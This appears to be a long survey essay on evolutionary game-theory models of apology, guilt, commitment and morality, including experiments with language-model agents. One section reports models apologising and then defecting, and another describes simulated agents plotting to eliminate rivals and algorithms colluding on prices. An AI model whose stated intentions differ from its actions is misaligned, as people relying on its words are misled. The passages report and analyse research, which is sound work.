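Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, examined what players do when an agreement breaks down. Two players agree to cooperate in every round of a game that lasts ten rounds on average. Anyone who defects must pay compensation of 4, and the agreement ends. If each player defects by accident in 10% of rounds, the agreement has a 19% chance of being broken each round, so it lasts fewer than four rounds on average.

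Without apologies, the most successful players proposed an agreement, kept it, and defected for the rest of the game once it was broken. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call this revenge. It usually did better than refusing to play on, and better than tit-for-tat. Despite the retaliation, agreements backed by revenge produced more cooperation than having no agreements, reaching about 60% at best.

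Revenge is still wasteful when the defection was an accident. The researchers therefore let a player who had defected apologise by paying the partner, who then forgave the defection and continued the agreement. The outcome depended on the size of the payment. Defecting saves a player the cost of cooperating, which is 1 here, so a player who apologises with less than 1 still profits. With b = 2 and an apology of 0.5, a fake who defects and apologises in every round earns 1.5 per round, compared with 1 for each of two honest players. The fake's victim, who keeps forgiving, loses 0.5 per round.

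Cheap apologies therefore produced less cooperation than revenge alone. Against a player who takes revenge, the same cheat would profit once, pay 4 in compensation and face defection for the rest of the game. With a cheap apology, the cheat avoids both the compensation and the defection by paying 0.5 a round.

If the apology costs more than 1, a cheat loses by defecting and apologising, while an honest player pays only for occasional accidents and keeps a valuable agreement. The threshold is about 1.19 against cheats who accept agreements but leave others to pay for arranging them. Honest apologisers did best when an apology cost between 1 and 4, where 4 is the compensation for ending the agreement. With errors in 10% of rounds, they did best until the cost reached about 7, when revenge again became the most successful strategy.

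Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call an apology in the right range "sincere", which is misleading because in this model the word means only that the apologiser gives up enough payoff. A player who hated apologising but gave up 2 units would count as sincere, unlike a truly sorry player who could give up only 0.5.

In another version, players chose both how much to offer for their own mistakes and how much to demand for other players' mistakes. Demanding more than they would offer was always a bad strategy. Two players who both did this could never forgive each other.

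### Guilt that others can see

People judge an apology by signs of real guilt as well as by what the apologiser gives up to make it. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (Rosenstock and O'Connor, 2018) includes these signs in its model. Guilt-prone players cooperate until a partner defects, and then defect for the rest of the game unless the partner apologises. They apologise for their own accidental defections and always convince other guilt-prone players. Fakers defect in every round and apologise each time, but each fake apology has only a certain probability of working.

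In this model, a payoff penalty for apologising and the ability to detect fake apologies can substitute for each other. Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations for each setting, with games of 20 rounds on average and errors in 1% of actions, and counted how often the population ended up guilt-prone instead of defecting. Guilt evolved most often with a penalty of 0.4 when 95% of fake apologies worked, and with a penalty of 0.2 when 90% worked. When fakes were easier to spot than that, any penalty made guilt less likely to evolve, because honest players bore it too.

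These costs are well below the threshold of 1 in Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues' model, although cooperating costs 1 in both models. The difference arises because some fake apologies are detected. If 95% of them work, a faker makes about 20 successful ones on average before one fails, and a guilt-prone partner then defects permanently. If every fake apology worked, fakers would again profit from any apology that cost less than about 1.

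Longer games also favoured guilt, since a forgiven player has more future cooperation to gain. But a population of defectors is always stable in this model, so guilt has to become common before it can sustain itself. Rosenstock and O'Connor acknowledge that they don't explain how apologising and forgiving came to belong to the same strategy. A player who apologised to partners who never forgave would lose payoff and gain nothing in return.

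### Apologies by language models

The players in these models apologise because their strategy requires it. Language models apologise in words that sound like a person's. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models' behaviour matches their apologies, using Mistral Large 3, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each model played a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, scored in penalty points. In one version, each copy got 2 points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 0 and the cooperator got 10.

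The researchers told the copies how the first round had ended instead of having them play it, so that every model faced the same situations. Each copy then decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and chose a reason from a list that included remorse and repairing trust. Finally, each copy saw the other's decision and chose whether to cooperate.

The experiment produced 8,640 records of such games. In 480 of them, apologies were free and the copies knew only how the last round had ended. In another 7,680, they also knew how the round before that had ended and who had apologised in it. In the remaining 480, a copy that apologised could offer compensation by taking over some of its partner's penalty points.

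GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting and rarely after cooperating. Claude was less consistent and sometimes apologised even after mutual cooperation. With the extra history, it apologised for exploiting its partner about 70% of the time if both copies had apologised in the previous round, but only 23% of the time if it alone had. Without the extra history, Mistral apologised every time its partner had exploited it.

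The table covers cases where a model had defected against a cooperating partner and then apologised. The first two percentage columns cover free apologies, and the last two apologies with compensation.

| | Free: model cooperated | Free: partner cooperated | How often it paid, when it could | Paid: model cooperated | Paid: partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 36% | 43% |
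| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 60% | 3% |

Claude's free apologies gave some information about whether it would cooperate, since it cooperated only 41% of the time when it had exploited its partner and did not apologise. After mutual defection, Mistral was less likely to cooperate if it had apologised (about 49% of the time) than if it hadn't (94%).

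Gemini's results most closely resemble what the theory of costly apology predicts. Its partner cooperated all eight times that Gemini paid, but four of the 22 times that it apologised without paying. Claude's results show the opposite pattern, with mutual cooperation after nine of 16 unpaid apologies and three of 14 paid ones. Mistral always paid, and its partner almost never forgave it. In the compensation experiment, copies of Mistral that had been exploited defected in 59 of 60 cases, compared with 39 for Gemini, 28 for Claude and two for GPT-5.5. Because the models chose when to pay, these differences don't prove that paying changed what the partner did.

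Some of the mismatch between words and actions may be confusion. The prompts called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", and Claude and Mistral sometimes proposed that both copies choose Option A in order to cooperate. A model that proposes Option A and then chooses it has acted as it proposed, even though it has defected. The compensation was also a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because the transfer didn't count towards any later score. The copies saw the adjusted penalties, but the experiment ended with their next choice.

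The models' stated reasons also did not reliably predict whether a game would end in mutual cooperation. When the models had information about the earlier round and their stated reason was to repair trust after exploiting a partner, about 74% of Claude's games ended in mutual cooperation, compared with 23% of Mistral's. Ufeoshi and colleagues do not conclude that any of the models felt remorse or meant to deceive.

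### Is it guilt or only a penalty?

Functionalists in the philosophy of mind define a mental state by its causes and effects. On this view, guilt is roughly an unpleasant state that results from one's own wrongdoing and leads to amends or reform. The guilt cost γ has some of these features. It follows a defection, makes the agent worse off and, in the reformers, comes with a change of behaviour.

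Mistral's apologies for being exploited fail this standard, because Mistral had done nothing to feel guilty about. GPT-5.5 comes closer to meeting it, since it apologised almost only for its own defections, usually paid compensation when it had exploited its partner, and then cooperated. But it could have learned that pattern from human text, and the experiment can't show whether a single state inside the model produced all three responses.

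Rosenstock and O'Connor make a more modest claim. They say that "guilt-prone" names a behavioural strategy and that their players feel nothing. In humans, guilt causes people to apologise and make amends. If that behaviour is an advantage in certain conditions, so is guilt. This holds even if something else could have caused the same behaviour, just as a long neck helps a giraffe even though giraffes could have evolved another way to reach food. The argument is sound for humans because we already know that they feel guilt, but we can't use it to show that a machine with the same strategy feels guilt.

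A critic can further object that γ lacks much of what makes guilt a moral emotion. Cimpeanu and colleagues describe guilt as including the thought "I ought not to have done that". They add that it is a judgement about one's own earlier judgement, because an act that seemed right at the time no longer does. Their players make no such judgements, since the programmer decides that defection is wrong and the players never reconsider. Renaming γ a "defection tax" would change none of the payoffs or results.

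The model also lacks the causal link between guilt and reform that the functionalist needs. People reform partly because guilt hurts, but in the model the guilt cost γ and the reform are separate parts of a strategy, so one player incurs γ and reforms while another incurs it in every round and never does. A high γ makes reformers more common in the population, but it does not cause any individual player to reform.

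Social guilt raises another difficulty. The 2023 version of the study calls it "self-defeating" to feel guilty without regard to what others feel about their own defections. It recommends that an agent whose defecting partner shows no guilt should feel none, or should get rid of its guilt without any loss to itself. This is reasonable advice for avoiding exploitation. But stealing from an unrepentant thief is still stealing, and guilt that disappears whenever it would put the agent at a disadvantage looks more like bargaining than conscience.

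The functionalist can reply that human guilt is selective too. As Cimpeanu and colleagues note, people feel guiltier about harming members of their own group than about harming outsiders. The functionalist can also accept that the present models are too simple and ask for ones in which the agent works out whom it has harmed and what it should have done instead, and changes its behaviour as a result. Such models would capture much more of guilt's functional role, but they still wouldn't satisfy critics who think guilt must be felt.

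The critic seems right about the existing models. They contain a penalty that serves some of the functions of guilt, and they explain when an agent benefits from having it. This may be enough for a designer who only wants agents to cooperate. But suppose an agent breaks a promise to meet someone because it has stopped to help at an accident. If the program counts every broken promise as a defection, the agent incurs the penalty γ. A person in the same position might apologise for not turning up, but would have no reason to feel guilty.

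## Populations whose members reason

Someone who breaks a promise in order to help at an accident can work out that the promise mattered less. The players in the models of guilt and commitment can't reason this way. A logic program can let one consideration override another, but it models only a single agent's reasoning. Pereira and Saptawijaya recognise this gap in their own work between agents that reason in isolation and populations whose members barely reason.

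Even players that recognise intentions or apologise can only swap one whole strategy for another. Pereira and Saptawijaya write that they have not yet let strategies evolve by using rules to adopt features of other strategies.

### What a bridge would need

In an evolutionary model of the imaginary town where nobody stops for pedestrians, a driver can only copy another driver or carry on as before. If she could reason, she might keep most of her habits but begin to stop outside the school. She might also ask whether the town's norm is a good one. To do that, she must be able to state the norm and compare it with her other beliefs.

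An agent might also accept a new rule from someone else. Logic programs can already do this, as the robot did when the princess forbade it to kill humans. But in a population, many agents would impose rules on each other at once. Some of the rules would conflict, and each agent would need grounds for accepting one agent's rule over another's.

Reasoning also takes time, and a simulated population makes many decisions. Pereira and Saptawijaya partly address this problem with their program QUALM, which can store the solutions it finds so that an agent can reuse an old decision immediately and reconsider it later. They compare this to the fast and slow processes in human moral judgement.

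Their bridging proposal is mostly the question of whether findings about individuals who learn within a fixed group also hold for evolving populations, and vice versa. They cite studies in which the findings carry over for certain learning methods. Such a transfer is plausible for a learner that only repeats what has succeeded, since its habits shift towards successful actions much as a population shifts towards successful strategies. It is less plausible for an agent that can refuse an advantageous norm because it is unjust.

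Pereira and Saptawijaya leave open which mental abilities preserve the match, and they don't present a population of logic programs. For human morality, they confidently answer yes, because morality concerns groups, requires thought, and must have evolved through both. That is a good reason to want a joint model, but they don't provide one.

### A society of hunter-gatherers

Large language models make agents that reason easier to simulate, because the agents can discuss a rule, remember who broke it and change their plans without anyone writing the reasoning as logic. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses such agents to simulate a prehistoric society.

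Each simulation starts with eight agents, all run by the model GPT-5-mini. An agent has health points, which it loses over time and regains by gathering plants or hunting. Gathering is safe but restores little health. Agents can regain more by hunting, and because prey fights back, they do better hunting together. The agent that strikes the final blow gets all the meat unless it chooses to share. Agents can also talk, give health to others, rob, fight and reproduce. No agent lives past 20 steps, so only families can last a full 80-step run. A parent loses 10 health points at each birth and the child starts with 3, so a child usually needs somebody to feed it.

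The researchers wrote four moral types, based on the philosopher Peter Singer's idea that moral concern can expand outwards from the self:

- **Selfish** agents want to survive and have as many children as possible, but do nothing for the children afterwards.
- **Kin-focused** agents care for their relatives and may rob or kill anyone else.
- **Reciprocal** agents care for those who would care for them in return.
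- **Universal** agents care for everyone, including people who have harmed them. They may stop working with someone who exploits them, but they never rob or fight.

Each run begins with two agents of each of the four types. An agent's type is a passage in its prompt, which it cannot change and which its children inherit without mutation. The simulation can therefore show which types last, but no new morality can arise in it.

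Zhou and colleagues ran 20 simulations in four settings. In the baseline, food is plentiful, agents have two rounds of talking and sharing before each round of hunting and gathering, and all agents can see each other's types. Each other setting changes one of these conditions. The table shows, for each type, the number of runs in which at least one agent was alive at step 80. Several types could survive the same run, and in two runs all the agents died.

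| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One social round | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Kin-focused agents did best in the baseline, partly because universal agents helped them early on while they saved their own surplus for their families. With only one social round, kin-focused agents often missed the signals they wanted before joining a hunt. Reciprocal agents did well when food was scarce because they could see whom to trust. When they couldn't see other agents' types, they sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and excluded them. Universal agents didn't need to judge who was cooperative because they help everybody.

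Zhou and colleagues conclude that the effort needed to judge others changes which moral type wins. They say universal agents lead in both settings where judging takes more effort, one with hidden types and one with a single social round. But reciprocal agents survived more often than universal ones in the setting with a single social round, so only the four runs with hidden types support the conclusion.

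Universal agents survived all four runs with hidden types and four of the eight baseline runs. If hiding the types made no difference, the eight runs they survived would include all four hidden-type runs by chance about 14% of the time. The same calculation gives 3% for the disappearance of kin-focused agents when food is scarce, so that result has better support.

### How much the prompts supplied

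Zhou and colleagues accept that individual agents follow instructions, and they call only the results for the population emergent. But the prompts specified more than the agents' moral types. Agents of every type had to keep a detailed record of each hunt, including whether the killer had shared the meat fairly, whether he was a free-rider and how to retaliate. They had to start planning retaliation if he had shared nothing after three steps. Because the prompts required every agent to track fairness, the simulation can't show how people came to care about it.

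Some behaviour went beyond the prompts, which permitted fighting but didn't require the plans that agents made in one run with scarce food. A selfish agent attacked the only other selfish agent, reasoning that its own type was its most dangerous rival. Meanwhile, a reciprocal agent proposed that the others eliminate both selfish agents, and both died childless.

To test robustness, the researchers repeated the baseline eight times with each of two other models. Kin-focused agents again survived most often, in seven runs with Qwen-3.5 and five with Kimi-K2.5. They also survived most often when the population started with 16 agents, though in only two of four runs. GPT-5 guessed each agent's type from its behaviour with an accuracy of 0.89. Removing the agents' memory lowered this to 0.78, but rewording the prompts lowered it by only about 0.03.

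These checks show that agents behaved as their prompts described and that the success of kin-focused agents doesn't depend on one model. But all the checks used the baseline setting, so they don't test whether hiding the types changes the winner.

### Paying when nothing is at risk

If language-model agents reason about their circumstances, they should act differently when the circumstances change. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game about preventing a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, the disaster destroys all their savings with probability p.

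A player who contributes an equal share of the target gives 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player can expect to keep 40 × (1 − p), which is also 20 when p is 0.5. A group therefore maximises its expected payoff by contributing nothing when the risk p is below 0.5 and exactly meeting the target when it is above 0.5. When p is 0, a player who contributes loses money without helping anyone.

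Each of five models played with copies of itself. Four contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero, and Grok 4.20 usually contributed far more. Human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules did respond to the risk, reaching the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

Four of the five models also contributed when there was no risk. The prompt called the pool a "climate account" and the loss a disaster, but neutral wording made little difference. A statement that only the player's own final cash mattered had a larger effect. The table shows the average contribution per player.

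| | No risk, original prompt | No risk, cash goal | 10% risk, cash goal | 90% risk, cash goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Even with the cash goal, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing an equal share at high risk. Not knowing which plan paid better doesn't fully explain this. When asked in separate calls, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified the better-paying plan at each level of risk, but they contributed almost the same amount whatever the risk. Extreme caution might explain their contributions when there is some risk, but not when there is none.

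The models responded to their partners, though not always sensibly. When Grok played with five scripted partners who always gave 4, it contributed about 16 more units after the outcome was certain. Bad arithmetic may explain some of this, since the prompt didn't show the running total. Huynh and colleagues chose models that companies might run in large numbers, and two of the five were versions without a reasoning mode. Stronger models may adapt better, although the researchers cite a finding that reasoning models can free-ride more in similar games.

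Huynh and colleagues then used the payoffs from mixed groups to simulate evolution, with agents copying more successful models by the Fermi rule. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least. At 90% risk, the selected groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the researchers picked a model at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini, which almost always contributed exactly its share. These results bear directly on Pereira and Saptawijaya's question about groups and populations, because they suggest that what succeeds within one group may not succeed in a larger population.

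This simulation selects among finished models, none of which can revise its strategy. Huynh and colleagues cite two other experiments that come closer to allowing revision. In one, language models wrote the strategies for a similar game, and imitation of the successful ones led larger groups to selfish outcomes that left everyone worse off. In the other, Luis Celiktemel and colleagues let the agents' prompts evolve. The prompts came to produce defection when selection acted on individuals but stayed cooperative when it acted on groups.

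### Agreeing on a letter

Language-model agents can also develop a shared convention that nobody wrote into their prompts. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent chose one of ten letters, and both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five meetings, and their prompt didn't mention a wider population. With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using the same letter by about round 15.

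Some letters became the convention more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In games with only two letters, agents with no history chose each about equally often, but a preference had appeared by their third meeting. Testing one agent at a time would have missed this bias, which developed in the population. A large enough minority that always used the other letter could overturn a convention, but it had to be larger when the convention was the letter the population tended to favour.

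### Recalled or emergent?

Language models' training data includes a great deal of text about cooperation, including research on these games. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described the letter game to 14 models and asked them about it. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best strategy was to repeat a successful move, and many predicted that play would settle on one action. Agents that recalled this from training would produce the same results as agents that developed a convention by interacting.

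Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the letters are equivalent, so earlier research could not have shown which one to choose. The models also assumed they were playing against a single partner. If they had all followed their own recommendation and stuck to their first success, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed. Agents following a memorised script also would not have let a minority change their convention.

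This is a good defence of the letter experiment, but it doesn't extend to simulations of morality. People have no settled view on which letter to use, but they have written a great deal that praises sharing and warns about cheats. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that recall may spoil experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. In their informal tests, most models gave existing research as the basis for their choices.

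Zhou and colleagues note that their results broadly agree with established theories of kinship and reciprocity. The results would also agree if the model were recalling those theories from its training data. Repeating the simulation with other models doesn't rule this out, because they were presumably trained on much of the same text. But recall can't explain everything. In one run, a kin-focused parent had a child, gave the child some of its remaining health and starved. Birth and hunger would have reduced the parent's health whatever the model was trained on.

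*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) counts a regularity in a group's behaviour as a norm if the members maintain it through their reactions to each other and if similar groups could settle on something different. It proposes a test for each condition. For the first, researchers remove the members' power to affect each other's interests and see whether the regularity disappears. For the second, they run the simulation many times and see whether the outcome varies.

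The disaster game without risk comes close to the first test, because no player's contribution can affect anyone else's payoff. Four of the five models kept contributing, so the other players' power over their payoffs didn't sustain the habit. Anagnou and Salge call a regularity "emulated" if a group elsewhere maintained it. For these models, that group was presumably the human societies whose writing they learned from, though later training may also have encouraged them to contribute.

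Barrie and Törnberg ask for a completely new game or strict control over the training data to separate recall from emergence. They doubt that disguising a familiar game with strange symbols would be enough. For a simulation of moral evolution, the clearest control would be to train two models in the same way, but leave moral writing and research on cooperation out of one model's training text. Researchers could then put copies of each model into the same society without assigning them moral types. Recall would be the better explanation if only the copies trained on this material cooperated, while the conditions of the society would be the better explanation if both groups did. Moral ideas would be very hard to remove from the text because they run through novels, news and ordinary conversation, and a model trained without them might lack the concept of a promise.

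Another option is to use learners that were not trained on text. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing algorithms learned by trial and error in a simulated market. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts with temporary price wars. The prices they settled on varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings. None of this behaviour can be recall, but the algorithms cooperated at their customers' expense and could not reason about whether they should. Language models can, but they learned to do so from people who had already considered the question.

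## Whether evolved cooperation is morality

Evolutionary game theorists usually measure success by how often players cooperate. A market full of price-fixing algorithms would score very high on that measure, but hardly anyone would call it a moral community.

Modellers rarely spell out how a result about cooperation becomes a result about morality. Volkov, in *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model*, reconstructs the usual argument. People follow moral norms, and they deal with each other repeatedly. In the model, players who deal with each other repeatedly and copy success come to behave as the norms require. So the norms arose in the same way. Anyone who concludes from this that the model captures morality has to assume a good deal more:

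1. Behaving morally consists in cooperating.
2. A population that cooperates more is better off.
3. Players who behave as moral people do are moral, whatever moves them.
4. An explanation of why a norm spread also shows that people ought to follow it.
5. A model of morality can leave out culture and history.

Few modellers would accept all five, and those who only want to explain why people keep agreements don't need to. But Han and Pereira describe their results as "computational moral emergence", a stronger claim than that cooperation became common.

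### Cartels, gangs and seven kinds of cooperation

A donation game includes payoffs only for its two players. With b = 4 and c = 1, two neighbours who help each other with the harvest gain 3 each. Two firms that agree to keep prices high could gain the same amounts, but the game would leave out their customers' losses. Gang members who refuse to inform on each other are also cooperating, as in the original prisoner's dilemma. A model that counts only cooperation doesn't distinguish between these cases.

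Much of morality also has little to do with exchange. In the trolley problem, the workman on the side track has no agreement with the bystander and will never repay him. Cruelty to a stray dog is wrong even though the dog can't take part in an exchange. *Prismal view of ethics* (Isufi, Poje and colleagues, 2022) holds that the main purpose of ethics is to make groups perform better, yet it describes cooperation in social dilemmas as only one form of moral behaviour.

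Defenders of the first premise can answer that these examples rest on too narrow a view of cooperation. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) argue in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They use game theory to identify the problems, and predict that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting what others already possess.

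They checked this against the ethnographic records of 60 societies. The moral judgements they found on the seven behaviours were uniformly favourable. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, and they were equally common in all regions of the world.

This is good evidence that people everywhere approve of cooperation. It is much weaker evidence that morality contains nothing else, because Curry and colleagues looked for seven behaviours they had chosen in advance. To test the stronger claim, someone would have to list everything the 60 societies consider right or wrong and see how much of it the seven behaviours don't cover. Rules about food or the treatment of animals might be hard to fit into any of the seven.

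The theory also doesn't exclude the gang, whose members help their group, show courage and defer to their boss. Curry and colleagues could reply that the gang has its own morality. Isufi and colleagues make a similar point about slave-owning societies, which had rules of respect and cooperation among equals but did not count everyone as an equal. On this reading, the theory describes what a group treats as moral. Anthropologists have good reason to study that, but it gives a machine no reason to prefer the village's morality to the gang's.

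Even if the theory is right, the models of commitment and guilt cover only a small part of it. In a donation game, two strangers can exchange favours, but the game doesn't include relatives, superiors or property.

### When cooperation costs more than it brings

Cooperation in a donation game creates wealth because each cooperator gives the other player more than it gives up. But more cooperation may not be better overall, since the methods that produce it also have costs. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) accounts for these costs by measuring social welfare, defined as the population's total payoff minus whatever an outside institution spends.

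In one model, 50 players play a donation game in which a cooperator gives up 1 point to give another player 2. Some cooperators also give up 1 point to punish each defector they meet or, in a second version, to reward each cooperator. Punishment usually produced more cooperation than reward, but reward usually produced more welfare. Making punishments harsher without increasing the punisher's loss tended to reduce welfare.

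Punishing defectors is worthwhile only if it prevents enough later defection to make up for the losses. Suppose cooperating takes 1 from the punisher and gives 2 to the defector, and punishing takes another 1 from the punisher and 3 from the defector. The punisher ends with −2 and the defector with −1, for a total of −3, while two defectors would have had a total of 0.

Part of reward's advantage comes from how the comparison is set up. A player who gives up 1 unit so that a partner gains 3 is in effect playing a second, more profitable donation game, so it is not surprising that the total payoff rises. Real rewards such as praise or prizes may not be worth three times what the giver gives up.

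An institution can also overpay for cooperation. In the same donation game, everyone earns 1 if everyone cooperates. Suppose an institution rewards each cooperator with 3 but loses 30% of what it spends to administration. It must spend about 4.3 per person, so the net result per person is 1 + 3 − 4.3 = −0.3. Everyone cooperates, but society is worse off than if everyone had defected and the institution had spent nothing. With this rate of loss, Han and colleagues found that welfare was highest at a reward of about 1.2, where they estimated that only about half the players cooperated.

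Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, give a more general result. When some of the money is lost, the best amount to spend on each cooperator is either zero or close to the amount that just cancels the advantage of defecting. With 100 players, a benefit of cooperation b = 2, a cost c = 1 and a loss of 20%, their formula gives about 1.28 per cooperator. If players copy each other almost at random, the best amount is zero, because incentives hardly affect what they do. For punishment, the best amount was often zero, and the paper's example of an exception uses a benefit 25 times the cost. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) notes that stable populations with similar levels of cooperation can differ substantially in welfare after counting the cost of maintaining them.

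Among the strategies described earlier, commitment proposers lose little payoff when the cost of arranging agreements is low, but guilt can reduce payoffs far more. On the lattice with b = 2, social guilt could dominate even at a guilt cost of about 8, which leaves two such players with a payoff of 1 each after ten rounds, whereas two unconditional cooperators would have 10 each. The two pairs cooperate at almost the same rate, so a study that reported only that rate would miss the difference in payoffs.

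Han and colleagues propose that designers aim for welfare instead of cooperation, including when people disagree about which norm to promote. This repairs the second premise but replaces one moral assumption with another. Maximising total welfare is a utilitarian aim, and it would allow the surgeon to kill one patient to save five. Han and colleagues accept that a fairer distribution may be preferable to a larger total. A cartel's customers would also be left out of the total unless somebody decided to include them.

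### Paying for the coffee when nobody is looking

Volkov asks why people pay in a café they will never visit again when they could leave without paying. One customer pays because the waiter is watching, and another because it would be wrong not to. A model that records only who paid can't distinguish between them. The same problem arises with language models. Four of the five that Huynh and colleagues tested contributed even when there was no disaster to prevent, so their contributions at higher risk don't show that the risk made them contribute.

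Volkov reports two versions of this objection. The philosopher Justin D'Arms argued that if lost payoffs are enough to make an unfair player play fairly, as they are in these models, people would not need guilt. J. McKenzie Alexander, who built many such models, came to think that they could explain only why people act as if they were punishing defectors. He wrote that "we want an account of why people really punish."

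Economists have an answer that puts the motive into the model. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, let evolution act on preferences instead of actions. People choose whatever they prefer, and the preferences that bring higher material payoffs spread. Nobody can see anyone else's preferences. The preference that turns out to be stable mixes selfishness with a concern for what would happen if others acted in the same way:

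```
u(x, y) = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)
```

Here x is the agent's action, y is the partner's, and π is the agent's material payoff. The first term is what the agent will earn, and the second is what it would earn if the partner also chose x. The weight κ ranges from 0, for a purely selfish agent, to 1, for one that considers only the second term.

The formula gives a simple condition for cooperating in the donation game:

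- **If the partner cooperates,** cooperating is worth b − c, because both terms contain that payoff. Defecting is worth (1 − κ)b, because the agent would get nothing if both defected. Cooperating is better if b − c > b − κb, which simplifies to κb > c.
- **If the partner defects,** cooperating is worth −(1 − κ)c + κ(b − c), which simplifies to κb − c. Defecting is worth 0. Cooperating is again better if κb > c.

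With b = 4 and c = 1, an agent whose κ is above 0.25 therefore always cooperates, even with a known defector. It does so at a loss because its choice depends on more than its own payoff.

How much of this concern evolves depends on whom people meet. Let r be the difference between a cooperator's and a defector's chance of meeting a cooperator. Cooperators receive the benefit b more often than defectors, by the amount r, but always lose c, so they do better than defectors if rb > c. In Alger and Weibull's model the stable κ equals r, so agents evolve to cooperate under the same condition. But in most of the commitment models everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, so r is zero. The theory then predicts purely selfish agents, who keep an agreement only because breaking it would leave them worse off. It offers more support to models with networks, where similar players form clusters.

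The donation game also can't show which motive an agent has. An altruist who gives the partner's payoff a weight of α cooperates if αb > c. An altruist with α = 0.3 and a moralist with κ = 0.3 will therefore always make the same choice, although one cares about the partner and the other about what would happen if both acted alike. Their behaviour differs in other games. Alger and Weibull find in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* that either motive can lead to a better or worse outcome than selfishness.

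Requiring everyone to follow the same rule can work badly when people need to do different things. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Gabriel Istrate, 2020) discusses an example in which 20 people may each send in their name, and someone wins a prize only if nobody else does so. If all must follow the same rule, the best one is to send in your name with a probability of 1 in 20. Nobody wins about 62% of the time under this rule, whereas a group that picked one person to send in their name would always have a winner.

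Alger and Weibull call an agent with κ = 1 *homo kantiensis*, but Istrate describes the connection between such agents and Kant's own ideas as "quite loose". Kant asked whether everyone could act on a maxim without contradiction, whereas these agents ask how much they would earn if everyone acted as they do. Istrate also reports the philosopher Jon Elster's objection that this kind of reasoning is magical thinking, because one person's choice doesn't cause another's. Istrate replies that people do reason this way, and cites experiments in which they judged an act by imagining that everyone did it. Those experiments show that the reasoning is common, but they don't show that it is sound. A better answer is that κ is part of the agent's preferences, not its beliefs, since the agent above cooperated even though it knew its partner would defect.

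Volkov prefers to model emotions. In a small demonstration, 200 players in a network play a prisoner's dilemma, and some can get angry. An angry player suffers when a partner cheats, becomes more likely to punish, and gets satisfaction from punishing. Volkov identifies morality with having such emotions, so a player can have the moral emotion and still defect. This gives Alexander part of what he asked for, since something inside the player inclines it to punish without forcing it to.

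However, the payoffs may make anger too attractive. In one setting, a calm player who cooperates with a cheat gets 1. An angry player loses a further 1 to hurt feelings and 0.5 by punishing the cheat, but gains 2 in satisfaction from the punishment and ends with 1.5. Players switch between the calm and angry types by comparing payoffs, which seem to include this satisfaction. If so, anger spreads partly because the programmer made punishment satisfying. Alger and Weibull avoid this mistake because only material payoffs decide which preferences survive in their model. Volkov calls the demonstration "woefully bad" as a serious model of anger and offers it only to show that a model can contain a motive.

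### Fair shares and how to explain them

The fourth premise moves from explaining a norm to justifying it, but the explanation itself may be weaker than it looks. *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice* (D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny, 1998) proposes three standards for an evolutionary model of human behaviour. The model should be representative, meaning that our ancestors often faced situations like the game; robust, meaning that the result survives changes in the starting conditions and other settings; and flexible, meaning that the result doesn't depend on one particular psychological mechanism or on genes alone.

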